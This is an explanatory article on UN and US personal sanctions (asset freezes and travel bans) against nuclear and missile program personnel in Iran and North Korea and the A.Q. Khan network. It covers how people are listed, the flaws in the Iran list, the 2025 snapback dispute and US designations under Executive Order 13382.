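# Targeted sanctions and travel bans on nuclear and missile program personnel

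## What personal sanctions are and whom they were used against

Personal sanctions are restrictions that governments place on a named individual rather than a country or a class of goods. The two usual forms are the asset freeze, which stops others from dealing with the person's money or property, and the travel ban, which keeps the person out of other countries. The United States (since 2005) and the UN Security Council (since 2006) have used one or both against scientists, engineers, officers, officials and traders they linked to the nuclear and missile programs of Iran and North Korea. The United States also used them against members of the smuggling network around the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan.

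A personal sanction begins when an authority puts someone's name on a list. If the UN Security Council or one of its sanctions committees adds the name, the act is a listing, and every UN member state has to apply it. If a single government or the European Union adds the name under its own law, the act is a designation, and it binds the people and firms subject to that law. The textbook *Sanctions Law* dates this "individualization of sanctions" to around the turn of the century.

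### How the penalties work on one person

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear program in December 2006. Its *Resolution 1737* (2006) required all states to freeze any funds, financial assets and economic resources on their territory that a person named in the annex owned or controlled, including property that arrived later. States also had to stop their nationals, and anyone on their territory, from making money or resources available to that person. Both requirements also covered companies the person owned and people acting on the person's behalf.

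Suppose a listed engineer keeps savings in Vienna. The bank blocks withdrawals and transfers, but he still owns the balance, and the bank may keep crediting interest, which it must also freeze. Austria may release money for rent, food, medicine, taxes or a lawyer's fee if it first notifies the sanctions committee and the committee does not object within five working days. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval. He may pay a debt under a contract he signed before his listing, on ten working days' notice, if the contract has nothing to do with the banned goods and the money does not reach another listed person. A Dutch firm may not pay him for new consulting work. The freeze lasts until the Council or the committee removes his name.

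A travel ban obliges states to refuse a listed person entry or transit. It does not confine the person, and no state has to turn away its own nationals. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to be vigilant about people working on the Iranian program and required them to notify the committee when someone named in the annex entered or crossed their territory. It did not require states to keep such people out until March 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

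An embargo, by contrast, applies to goods. In the same 2006 resolution, the Council banned the supply of specified nuclear and missile items to Iran, whoever the buyer was. The freeze applies to a person, so it covers the proceeds of selling a flat as well as a payment for centrifuge parts. A full trade embargo reaches much further than either, affecting people with no part in the program. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and practitioners, ranked measures from most to least selective in *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012). The order is sanctions on individuals and companies, diplomatic sanctions, arms embargoes, bans on commodities such as diamonds, transport bans, restrictions on oil or finance, and comprehensive embargoes.

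A listing is not a criminal charge either, and the freeze takes effect without an arrest, proof of an offence or a trial. The Council's test in 2006 was whether someone was "engaged in, directly associated with or providing support for" the sensitive nuclear work or the development of delivery systems. A person can meet that test by doing an ordinary job that is lawful where he does it. A state can also freeze property within its reach without having the jurisdiction over the owner that a criminal court would need. In *Resolution 2161* (2014), on Al-Qaida sanctions, the Council reminded states that they must act regardless of a listed person's nationality or residence.

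In law, an asset freeze counts as prevention. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, has separate rules on terrorist financing and proliferation. Under the terrorism rule, reproduced in *Recommendation 6* of its Caribbean sister body, CFATF, a freeze may accompany criminal proceedings but does not depend on them. The proliferation rule, in CFATF's *Recommendation 7*, requires countries to freeze the assets of people on the relevant UN lists without delay, and it leaves any criminal measures in place. Germany's representative similarly told the Security Council in October 2001 that sanctions "should not be a punishment" and should lead to compliance with the UN Charter (*General issues relating to sanctions*, 2001). The person on the list may see little difference between a freeze and a punishment, because an open-ended freeze can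 cost more than a fine and is imposed with far less procedure.

### From embargoes to named targets

Governments turned to named targets largely because of the embargo on Iraq. The Security Council imposed this comprehensive embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq imported roughly 70% of its food at the time, and the embargo restricted the oil exports that paid for it. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces how a few numbers shaped opinion abroad. In 1995 two researchers used a small survey in Baghdad to estimate that 567,000 children had died. In 1999 Unicef ran a much larger survey, using Iraqi government field staff in the center and south of the country. Its data implied that mortality among children under five had risen from 56 to 131 per 1,000 births between the late 1980s and the late 1990s.

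That rise did not happen. Three surveys after the 2003 invasion all put the rate for 1995–2000 at about 40 per 1,000, with at most a slight increase in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. The belief that influenced governments in the 1990s was therefore partly a product of fraud. Dyson and Cetorelli still accept that Iraqis suffered hardship and that the embargo greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. The humanitarian case against broad sanctions also has support beyond Iraq. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (2025) reports harm to health on a scale similar to that of armed conflict, with the strongest effects from unilateral, economic and US sanctions.

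Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001) reported in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* that all UN sanctions since 1994 had been targeted. The Security Council had frozen only government assets in the Iraqi, Libyan and Yugoslav cases, but with the military junta in Haiti in 1994 it began to freeze the accounts of named individuals and bodies too. Switzerland then convened bankers, officials and academics at Interlaken to work out what a financial sanction on a named person requires, such as standard definitions and a way to identify the real owner of an account. Germany did the same for arms embargoes and travel bans. Both governments gave the Council handbooks with model wording in October 2001, and Sweden announced a further round on implementation.

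The final report of the Swedish round, the Stockholm Process, describes targeted sanctions as directed against political leaders, their key supporters and the resources essential for their rule. That description does not fit an engineer who oversees valve production for a state nuclear agency well.

Sanctions that spared civilians also appear to have been less effective. Cortright and colleagues assessed the fourteen UN cases since 1990 and found sanctions at least partly effective in three of the four comprehensive cases and two of the ten targeted ones. If stand-alone arms embargoes, which all failed, are excluded, the targeted sanctions were at least partly effective in two of five cases. They counted Iraq as a success because the embargo kept the regime from substantially rebuilding its military. These ratios deserve little weight because there were few cases and the criteria were modest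 by the researchers' own account, but it is plausible that comprehensive sanctions worked better. The Swiss representative was similarly cautious when he presented the Interlaken results to the Security Council, saying that targeted financial measures were not enough on their own to make a government change its behavior.

### Who worked in the programs

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) runs the country's declared nuclear program, including the uranium enrichment site at Natanz. The twelve people whom the Security Council named in 2006 give a fair cross-section of Iran's nuclear and missile work. Seven were there for nuclear work:

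- the AEOI's vice president for research and development
- the head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz
- the construction manager at Natanz
- the operational manager at Arak, the site of a heavy-water reactor project
- the adviser who managed production of centrifuge valves
- the director of a company that supplied Arak
- the rector of a military university

Four more worked on missiles: the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' air force, and the head, trade chief and finance chief of the state Aerospace Industries Organization. The twelfth, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, appeared under both headings. The resolution is in force again. The Arms Control Association dates the return of the earlier UN measures to 28 September 2025, a month after France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure.

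North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Its program developed around the reactor and laboratories at Yongbyon. Its personnel include scientists, plant managers, officials of the atomic energy bureau, and the party and army officials who oversee weapons production. The program also includes state trading companies. The best known, the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, sells arms and missile technology and posts representatives abroad. The companies' traders are government employees like the scientists, but their work depends on foreign customers, shippers and banks.

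The Khan network was a business that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until the trade came to light in 2003 and 2004. Khan had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, taken centrifuge designs home and led Pakistan's enrichment effort. His foreign partners in the network included Swiss and German engineers and a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, who arranged for a factory in Malaysia to make centrifuge parts. Most of the partners lived and banked in countries whose authorities could act against them.

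### What a listed person has abroad to lose

The same legal test covers the plant manager at Natanz and the trader in Dubai, because in 2006 the Council expressly counted involvement in buying the banned goods as support for the program. The sanctions affect the two men very differently, depending on what each has outside his own country.

Program personnel are the scientists, engineers, managers and officials whom a state employs in its weapons program. The state pays them in local currency, houses many of them and decides whether they may travel. Like every other state, Iran is in principle required to freeze the assets of sanctioned people, but a government that rejects the Council's demands is very unlikely to stop paying its own engineers. Foreign states can therefore take away only what those engineers have or hope for abroad, such as a conference, a fellowship, medical treatment or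 savings in a foreign bank. Some people have a lot to lose in this way, but many probably have almost nothing.

A procurement agent obtains parts or materials for a program, often from abroad. He needs a bank that will move dollars or euros, suppliers who will ship to him, and visas. An asset freeze directly harms his livelihood, and publicity alone may drive away customers.

Research on whole economies has found a similar pattern. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, argue that sanctions have less impact where there was little exchange beforehand. In their data, about a third of all sanctions changed the target's behavior, compared with almost half where trade with the sanctioning country exceeded 10% of the target's GDP. Nobody has run that calculation for individuals, so the finding applies to them only by analogy.

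Some people belong on both sides of this division. The trade chief of Iran's Aerospace Industries Organization was a state official whose job was to deal with foreign parties, and North Korea's trading representatives are in the same position. Agents also have more practice at hiding. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium lists front companies, third-country routes and family members among the common means of evasion, and a trader who already buys controlled goods under false descriptions knows most of them. He is most exposed when he is first listed, before he has rearranged his affairs.

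### Coercion, constraint and signaling

Whether a penalty works depends on its purpose. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium distinguishes three purposes, adapting a scheme by the political scientist Francesco Giumelli.

Coercion means getting the target to meet a demand. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite Yemen, where the threat of international sanctions was reportedly an important factor in President Saleh's decision to step down in 2012. Saleh could meet the demand himself by resigning, but a centrifuge engineer cannot suspend enrichment on his own. Sanctions on the engineer can coerce the state only if they lead him to resign or press his superiors, or if his superiors care about the sanctions for their own reasons.

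Constraint means denying the target what it needs for the forbidden activity, or at least making the activity slower and more expensive. It can succeed without changing anyone's mind. Examples include the travel bans and asset freezes on people the Council saw as threats to the peace processes in Angola and Liberia. In a weapons program, the natural target of constraint is the procurement agent, because lacking a bank account can delay a shipment.

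Signaling means showing the target, and others who might imitate it, that its conduct breaches an international norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that some of the men whom the Security Council listed for financing terrorism felt no shame, because they thought their cause was just, but their neighbors shunned them. Neighbors who regard the nuclear program as a national achievement may instead admire an engineer who is listed for working on it.

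One freeze can serve several of these aims at once. The Security Council undertook in the preamble to the 2006 resolution to "persuade" Iran to comply and to "constrain" its development of sensitive technologies. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium divided UN sanctions into 56 episodes and, in its preliminary count of 2012, judged them effective at coercion 13% of the time, at constraint 42% and at signaling 43%. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give later, lower figures of 10% for coercion and 27% each for constraint and signaling. Both sets of figures are for whole packages of measures, and only about a tenth of the episodes in the 2012 count concerned nuclear proliferation.

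No count of this kind isolates the effect of a penalty on one person. According to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), diplomacy accompanied 97% of the UN sanctions in the same database, and other regional or national sanctions accompanied 90%. Banks make the effect even harder to isolate, because a growing number refuse all business with a country when they cannot rule out that a payment will benefit someone on a list. In Iran's case, the same resolution imposed the asset freezes and the bans on nuclear and missile goods. If the program later slowed, a shortage of parts may explain it better than an engineer's frozen account. The evidence on the people themselves has to address the narrower question of whether a penalty on a person changes what a state does.

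## How the Security Council put Iranian and North Korean personnel on its lists

The Security Council lists people in two ways. It can name them in an annex to a resolution and vote on the whole text, or leave the decision to the sanctions committee for the country concerned, which works by consensus. A listing has the same legal force either way, but the voting rules are very different. Those rules largely explain who is on the Iran and North Korea lists and why both lists have stopped growing.

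### From a proposal to a listing

The governments that draft a resolution choose the names in its annexes. On Iran, these were mainly the five permanent members of the Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and Germany, which combined sanctions with offers of talks in what the Arms Control Association calls a "dual-track approach". A resolution passes if at least nine of the Council's fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it. Russia or China could press for a name to be dropped, but their last resort was to threaten to veto the whole resolution, including its trade bans and inspection rules. Governments negotiate the names in private, and the published annex contains only those that remain at the end.

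A sanctions committee has the same fifteen members as the Security Council but does not decide by majority vote. When a state proposes a name, the committee considers whether the person meets the test for listing. In 2006 the Council told the new 1737 Committee to require an explanation, "where possible", of why the person meets that test, along with any relevant identifying information. Committees often decide in writing under a no-objection procedure, in which a proposal passes if no member objects by a deadline. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), a briefing from an independent organization that follows the Council, says that in March 2026 the United States circulated a draft report on the 1737 Committee's work, China and Russia objected, and the committee had no report.

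Every member of a committee therefore has a veto, including the ten elected members, who have none in the Council itself. In June 2010 the Council passed a new resolution on Iran with twelve votes in favor, Brazil and Turkey against, and Lebanon abstaining. The resolution added Javad Rahiqi, the head of a nuclear technology center in Esfahan, to the list. If a state had proposed him to the committee instead, either Brazil or Turkey could have kept him off.

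Neither route involves a hearing, and the Council publishes little evidence. It listed Morteza Behzad in 2008, and the whole published case against him is that he was "involved in making centrifuge components". The entry for Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior scientist at Iran's defense ministry and former head of its Physics Research Center, is one of the fuller ones. According to that entry, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had asked to interview him about the center and Iran had refused. An outsider could check that against the agency's reports. Most of the other entries contain nothing comparable to check, and any supporting intelligence stays with the governments that hold it.

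A listing binds states at once, but border officers and banks usually act on national law, which can take longer to change. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's briefing paper *United Nations Sanctions (Iran) (Amendment) Regulation 2011* (2011), Hong Kong's government received Beijing's instruction to apply the June 2010 resolution that same month. The regulation that extended the entry ban to additional people took effect nine months later, on 25 March 2011.

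### How 43 Iranians came to be listed

*The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)*, as generated on 28 September 2025, contains 43 people. The UN Security Council added 41 of them through annexes, and the committee added the other two.

| Date | Decision | People added | Running total | Travel measure after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2006 | Resolution 1737 | 12 | 12 | Vigilance, and notice to the committee |
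| 24 March 2007 | Resolution 1747 | 15 | 27 | Vigilance and restraint, and notice |
| 3 March 2008 | Resolution 1803 | 13 | 40 | Ban on five people, notice for the other 35 |
| 9 June 2010 | Resolution 1929 | 1 | 41 | Ban on everyone listed |
| 18 April 2012 | 1737 Committee | 2 | 43 | Ban on everyone listed |

The Security Council listed the first twelve people in 2006, in an annex that contained little about them beyond their job titles. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1747 (2007)*, which passed unanimously, added fifteen names in two groups. Eight had roles in the programs or in financing them: Fakhrizadeh and a colleague at the defense ministry, the managers of Natanz and of a fuel research center at Esfahan, the heads of three missile manufacturers, and the chairman of Bank Sepah, which served the missile industry. The other seven were "key persons" of the Revolutionary Guards,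 including the commanders of its ground forces, its navy, and the Qods Force, its foreign operations arm.

The annex lists only a rank and a post for each of those seven officers. There is no claim in it that the commander of the navy, for example, had worked on a missile. The Council came closer to giving a reason three years later, when it noted in the preamble to the 2010 resolution the role of "elements" of the Revolutionary Guards, including those it had already named, in Iran's nuclear work and missile development. The Council was judging the organization and applied that judgment to its commanders.

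In March 2008 the Council listed people further down the hierarchy. Eight of the thirteen new entries are based on involvement in a technical task or project, such as centrifuge assembly, the production of very pure magnesium or management at the uranium conversion plant in Esfahan. The other five include the director of a uranium mine and Brigadier General Mohammad Reza Naqdi, the first person on the list whose entry mentions efforts to get around the sanctions. The Council also widened the grounds for listing, so that it and the committee could freeze the assets of anyone they found to have helped a listed person evade the sanctions, even if the helper had no connection to the nuclear or missile programs.

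This round's vote was also the first that was not unanimous. Indonesia abstained, saying it was not convinced that more sanctions would work. By June 2010, the Council had largely moved from listing people to listing companies. The annexes to that month's resolution, which Brazil and Turkey voted against, list one person, Rahiqi, and forty companies and other bodies, fifteen of them linked to the Revolutionary Guards and three to Iran's state shipping line.

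The committee's two additions, in April 2012, differed in describing what each man had done as well as the post he held. The committee listed Azim Aghajani and Ali Akbar Tabatabaei, both members of the Qods Force, for helping to breach the 2007 ban on Iranian arms exports. Fifteen governments can probably agree most easily on a specific breach of a rule that every Council member had voted for, but only two of the 43 names were added by consensus.

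No entry describes a private trader or a foreign supplier. The closest are the trade chief of the Aerospace Industries Organization, the chairman of Bank Sepah, Naqdi and the two Qods Force men. Otherwise, the list consists of people who worked for the Iranian state at home. The Council dealt with procurement mainly by listing companies. In 2008, for instance, it listed several front companies of the Aerospace Industries Organization and a firm that had tried to buy sensitive goods for a body already on the list, but it did not name the people who ran them. An agent can register another company more easily than he can change his identity, so this choice probably spared the people whom personal sanctions would have hindered most.

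### From vigilance to a travel ban

Travel restrictions tightened more slowly than the list grew. Under the 2006 rule of vigilance and notice, a state could still admit a listed person for any purpose. In March 2007 the Council changed the wording to "vigilance and restraint" and kept the duty to notify. It also asked states to take account of religious obligations, which mattered to Iranians who wanted to make the pilgrimage to Mecca.

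The first real ban, in March 2008, covered five men:

- Mohammad Qannadi, the AEOI's vice president for research and development
- Dawood Agha-Jani, head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz
- Behman Asgarpour, operational manager at Arak
- Seyed Jaber Safdari, manager of the Natanz enrichment facilities
- Amir Rahimi, head of the Esfahan fuel research center

All five people under the travel ban worked on the nuclear program. The ban did not cover the missile managers or the generals, although some of them had been on the list since 2006. The other 35 people on the list could still travel to any country that would admit them. The Council did not explain why it chose these five, who may have been the names the permanent members could agree on.

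In June 2010 the Council extended the travel ban to everyone on the list, including anyone the committee might add. The committee could still approve a trip for humanitarian or religious reasons, or because the trip would further the aims of the resolution. The Council also made allowance for Article XV of the IAEA's statute, which protects delegates to the agency, so an Iranian nuclear official might still be able to attend a meeting in Vienna. It also exempted travel connected with supplies for light-water reactors. That exemption suited Russia, which was building a light-water reactor at Bushehr, and it is one of the few visible signs of bargaining in the texts.

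### The 43 entries as data

To apply an asset freeze or travel ban, a bank or border post has to match a person with an entry on the list. Names alone are poor evidence, particularly names transliterated from Persian. A passport number is far better, and a date of birth helps. The table sorts the 43 entries by the work they describe and by the identifying details they contain.

| Group | Passport number | Date or year of birth, no passport number | Neither | Total |
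|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear scientists, managers and officials | 6 | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| Missile industry managers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Military officers and Qods Force members | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Bank chairman and head of a defense training institute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 15 | 43 |

Thirteen people have a military rank or belong to the Qods Force, and the other thirty are scientists, managers and officials. One of the thirteen, Lieutenant General Mohammad Mehdi Nejad Nouri, ran a military university and could equally be counted as an academic, which would make the split twelve and thirty-one.

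Sixteen entries have at least one passport number, and fifteen have neither a passport number nor a date of birth. All six missile managers have passport numbers, but only six of the 22 nuclear personnel do, and half of the 22 have neither detail. The list does not show where the numbers came from. A likely explanation is that the missile managers dealt with foreign suppliers and applied for visas, which left copies of their passports with other governments, while people who spent their careers inside a fuel plant left fewer records abroad. If so, the entries are weakest for the people who had least reason to travel. That limits the practical harm, but nobody could reliably apply the ban to one of them who did travel.

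Three of the first five men subject to the travel ban (Asgarpour, Safdari and Rahimi) are among the fifteen with neither detail, so immigration officers had to identify them by name and job title.

The identifying details the lists do give are often doubtful. Aghajani and Tabatabaei, the two Qods Force men, are listed with the same two passport numbers, 6620505 and 9003213, in opposite order. Two people cannot share a passport, so someone has probably mixed up the records. The mistake matters little while both men are under the same sanctions, but it would matter if the committee removed one of them. Bahmanyar Morteza Bahmanyar, the finance chief of the missile industry, is listed with two passport numbers that differ only in their first character, a capital I in one and the digit 1 in the other. Naqdi is listed with four possible dates of birth, from 1949 to 1961, and two possible birthplaces.

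Names can also make it hard to identify the people listed. The entry for Hosein Salimi, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' air force, has nine alternative spellings. The director of the Saghand uranium mine is listed as Ghasem Soleymani and the commander of the Qods Force as Qasem Soleimani, two spellings of what is in practice the same Persian name. The commander's entry has a birth date, a birthplace and a passport number, but the mine director's has none of these, so a bank with a customer called Ghasem Soleymani has almost no way to tell whether he is the listed man.

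The data are also old. The committee last amended 42 of the entries on 17 December 2014, and it never amended the one for Jafar Mohammadi, the adviser on centrifuge valves. Only two entries show how long a passport was valid. Ali Hajinia Leilabadi's expired in October 2005, fourteen months before the Council listed him. Iran issued a diplomatic passport to Hamid-Reza Mohajerani, a production manager at the Esfahan conversion plant, in June 2014, six years after the Council listed him, and it expired in June 2019. Both passports were valid for five years. If that is the normal term, every passport on the list had expired by the end of 2019. Banks can still use the old numbers to search their records, but the numbers are of little use for border checks.

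The list also still includes Soleimani and Fakhrizadeh, who both died in 2020, and describes many others by posts they held well over a decade ago.

### North Korea

The Council set up the North Korean sanctions in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test, with resolution 1718. It provided for an asset freeze and a full travel ban from the start, but it named nobody and left the names to the 1718 Committee. The committee listed no person for almost three years. After the second nuclear test, in May 2009, the Council directed it to act within thirty days, and in July it listed five men:

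- Ri Je-son, director of the General Bureau of Atomic Energy
- Hwang Sok-hwa, a senior official of the same bureau
- Ri Hong-sop, former director of the Yongbyon nuclear research center
- Yun Ho-jin, director of Namchongang Trading Corporation
- Han Yu-ro, director of Korea Ryongaksan General Trading Corporation

Two of the five ran trading companies, so people who bought and sold abroad were on this list from the beginning. The Council added seven more people in two resolutions in early 2013. Most of the growth came in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea carried out three nuclear tests and many missile launches:

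| Resolution | Date | People added |
|---|---|---|
| 2270 | March 2016 | 16 |
| 2321 | November 2016 | 11 |
| 2356 | June 2017 | 14 |
| 2371 | August 2017 | 9 |
| 2375 | September 2017 | 1 |
| 2397 | December 2017 | 16 |

The last of these annexes listed fourteen representatives of North Korean banks abroad and two leading figures in the missile program. In March 2018 the committee added Tsang Yung Yuan, a Taiwanese businessman who had helped to arrange North Korean coal exports, bringing the total to 80 people. As with Iran, nearly all the names came from annexes to resolutions, which listed 74 of the 80, and the committee added the other six. But the Council had learned to list agents, who have more to lose abroad, as well as officials.

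The North Korean travel ban is also wider in that resolution 1718 applies it to the people responsible for the weapons programs "together with their family members". The four Iran resolutions have no such provision. If an official never leaves Pyongyang, a child's place at a foreign university or a spouse's medical treatment abroad may be the only thing that foreign governments can withhold. An obvious objection is that the relatives have not necessarily done anything wrong.

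Council members stopped agreeing on new names in 2018. That August the United States proposed listing a Russian bank and a North Korean banker in Moscow, among others, and Russia blocked the request. In January 2022, after a series of missile tests, the United States proposed listing five North Koreans, and China and Russia held up the proposal. Four months later China and Russia vetoed a US draft resolution to tighten the sanctions, so new names could not be added through either the sanctions committee or a new resolution.

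### How snapback restored the Iran list

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which the Council endorsed in resolution 2231. The earlier resolutions and the 1737 Committee ended in January 2016, although some of the people on the Iran list stayed under restrictions for longer.

The negotiators foresaw that Iran might violate the agreement and that Russia or China might then veto new sanctions. Snapback avoids this problem by restoring the old resolutions unless the Council votes to keep the sanctions lifted. A state that takes part in the agreement starts the process by notifying the Council that another participant is seriously failing to perform. The Council then has thirty days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that resolution, and their return requires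 no further vote that an opponent could block.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council rejected a South Korean draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension, which the Council rejected on 26 September. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update September 26 2025* (2025) cites a report that Iran offered inspectors immediate access to Natanz if the Council accepted their proposal. The three European governments had offered an extension in July, on condition that Iran cooperate fully with the IAEA.

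The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already 28 September in Europe, so sources use both dates. The United Nations press release *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* (June 2026) reports that the committee's website and sanctions list also returned. Iran Watch (2025) notes that the European Union quickly issued the regulations its members needed. All 43 people, including those whom the 2015 agreement had released, were again under both the asset freeze and the travel ban, though nobody had reviewed their entries first.

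### The dispute over whether the list is in force

China, Russia and Iran maintain that none of this had any legal effect. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Council's 9 June 2026 meeting, contains much of the argument on both sides.

The status of the old sanctions depends largely on whether the European letter of August 2025 was a valid notification. Russia argues that it was not, because the three governments had repeatedly violated the 2015 agreement and resolution 2231 and so had forfeited the right to invoke its remedies. Russia also argues that they skipped a step, because the agreement requires the parties to take a dispute through a special procedure in Vienna before they bring it to the Council. If the letter was invalid, the vote of 19 September had no effect on the old sanctions.

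Britain and France reply that the three governments followed resolution 2231 exactly. They say Iran had persistently broken its commitments since 2019, while the Europeans met theirs as far as they could and kept negotiating until the summer of 2025. France cited proposals in 2021 and 2022 that Iran did not take up, and a stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, for which France sees no civilian use.

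The two sides also disagree about what expired. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, when the Council would close its file on the Iranian nuclear program. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* reports a letter to the UN Secretary-General in which Iran's chargé d'affaires argued that every measure, mandate and reporting duty under the resolution ended that day. Russia adds that the older resolutions had already lost their force in 2015. Britain, France, Germany and their allies answer that snapback took effect three weeks before the deadline, so only the paragraphs that had suspended the sanctions lapsed and the sanctions continue.

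Russia also considers that the UN Secretariat broke Article 100 of the UN Charter, which requires it to be independent of governments, when it restored the website and the list. France regards the Secretariat's conduct as confirmation that the resolutions apply, and points out that the IAEA has also reported on Iran on that basis. Neither point does much to settle whether the resolutions apply, because the Secretariat and the IAEA do not decide what the Council's resolutions mean.

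The European case on the mechanism is stronger. China objects that the Council never reached a consensus on the three governments' right to invoke snapback, but requiring consensus would let a permanent member block the return of sanctions, which the procedure exists to prevent. The argument that the old resolutions ended in 2015 is similarly weak, because snapback was a means of reviving them. Russia's point about the Vienna procedure is more serious. It depends on whether that procedure was a condition for notifying the Council or a separate matter between the parties, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about that.

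Most of the Council sides with the Europeans. In March 2026 and again in June, it voted on whether to hold a meeting on the committee's work. Both times, eleven members voted in favor, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Vetoes do not apply to procedural votes like these, so the meetings went ahead.

### A list that nobody can change

The committee still decides by consensus, and it has done very little. *Iran*, a Security Council Report briefing from June 2026, describes a US proposal to update the list and a Secretariat proposal to appoint eight experts. The committee approved neither, apparently because China and Russia objected. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that by September 2026 the committee had not met since its return. It also had no chair, according to The National's *Russia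 and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week after that article, China and Russia vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

The process for releasing frozen money kept working. By June 2026 the committee had received thirteen requests and objected to none. China and Russia responded to each with a letter saying that they did not recognize the committee. A release for basic expenses goes ahead unless the committee objects in time, but changing the list requires the committee to act.

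The 43 entries therefore stay as they are, including the dead men, shared passports and outdated posts. The committee cannot realistically add a scientist who rose to prominence after 2012, correct a birth date or remove someone who has left the program. Countries also treat the list differently. A bank in Frankfurt has to freeze Rahiqi's account, while China and Russia have told the committee that they do not consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

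## National designations, chiefly by the United States

The Security Council has added nobody to its Iran or North Korea lists since 2018, but governments can still sanction people under their own laws. The United States has done so most often. Its main instrument against weapons programs is Executive Order 13382, which President George W. Bush signed on 28 June 2005, eighteen months before the Council named its first Iranians. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block foreign property and forbid transactions during a declared emergency. An earlier order had allowed the State Department to bar foreign suppliers from selling to the US government, receiving US aid or exporting to the United States, but not to freeze their assets.

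### The grounds for a designation

Bush named eight organizations in the annex to the White House's *Executive Order 13382* (2005): three from North Korea, four from Iran (including the AEOI) and one from Syria. Section 1(a) contains three grounds for adding anyone else:

- The Secretary of State finds that a foreigner has done, or tried to do, something that materially contributed to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or that risks doing so.
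- The Secretary of the Treasury finds that someone has given, or tried to give, money, goods, technology or services to such activity or to a person whose property the order already blocks.
- The Secretary of the Treasury finds that someone acts for a blocked person, or that a blocked person owns or controls them.

Each department must consult the other and the Attorney General. The wording does not require the person to have known what the work was for.

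The second and third grounds let officials designate those who supported or acted for a party already designated, and each new designation can lead to others in the same way. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, calls these "derivative designations". In October 2005 it designated eight subsidiaries of two North Korean companies in the annex, and in January 2006 it designated two companies that acted for the AEOI. The first eighteen parties designated under the order were all organizations, and individuals were added later.

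### From a lead to the SDN List

Robert Werner, then OFAC's director, described the designation procedure to Congress in February 2006 (Werner 2006, *House Financial Services Committee Hearing*). An investigator starts with a lead, such as an intelligence report, a tip or a newspaper article, and considers whether the person fits one of the grounds for designation and whether designating them would disrupt a larger network. The investigator then collects evidence from sources such as company records, court transcripts, informants' statements and classified reports. This evidence forms the administrative record on which the decision must rest, which can run to hundreds of pages.

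The evidence must provide a "reasonable basis for believing" that the person meets one of the order's grounds for designation, a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. Lawyers at the Treasury and the Justice Department review the file, and other agencies check that publication would not expose a source or disrupt an investigation or a negotiation. The director then signs a blocking order.

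The target gets no warning. Bush wrote in the order that prior notice would make the sanctions ineffective because people can move money instantly. OFAC announces the decision by adding the person to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), which thousands of companies around the world use to screen customers and payments.

A designated person can petition OFAC for removal or sue, although such lawsuits have been hard to win. OFAC designated Fulmen, an Iranian company, in November 2011. Fulmen sued seven years later, claiming that OFAC had merely copied a mistaken EU designation, according to Willkie's *District court denies challenge to Iranian company's SDN designation* (2020). Its challenge relied on the Fifth Amendment and the law governing federal agencies' decisions, and the court rejected it in March 2020.

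### What follows for the person

US citizens, residents and companies must freeze any of the designated person's property that they hold, and may not provide him with money, goods or services. The same applies to any company in which blocked persons together own at least half. The order also forbids donations of items such as food and medicine, which the emergency-powers law would otherwise allow. OFAC can license exceptions, and Werner noted that someone with a house in the United States might need a license to keep living there. Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures* reports that since 10 September 2026 OFAC has presumed that it will refuse Iran-related license applications, with limited exceptions.

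Few Iranian engineers are likely to own anything in the United States, so the order's effect on them depends on secondary sanctions, which are penalties the United States threatens against foreigners who do business with a designated person. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for him can lose its correspondent accounts, the US bank accounts it uses to move dollars. A foreign supplier who helps him can also be put on the SDN List. Neither has broken its own country's law, but for most international banks one Iranian customer is not worth the risk of losing access to dollars.

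The Treasury has recently acted against banks over other Iranian business. In late August 2026 it proposed cutting off the five United Arab Emirates branches of Egypt's Banque Misr from correspondent accounts, and a week later it blocked the property of Golden Global Bank in Turkey. Neither action was based on dealings with a listed scientist, but both make the threat of such action more believable to a bank that has a listed scientist as a customer.

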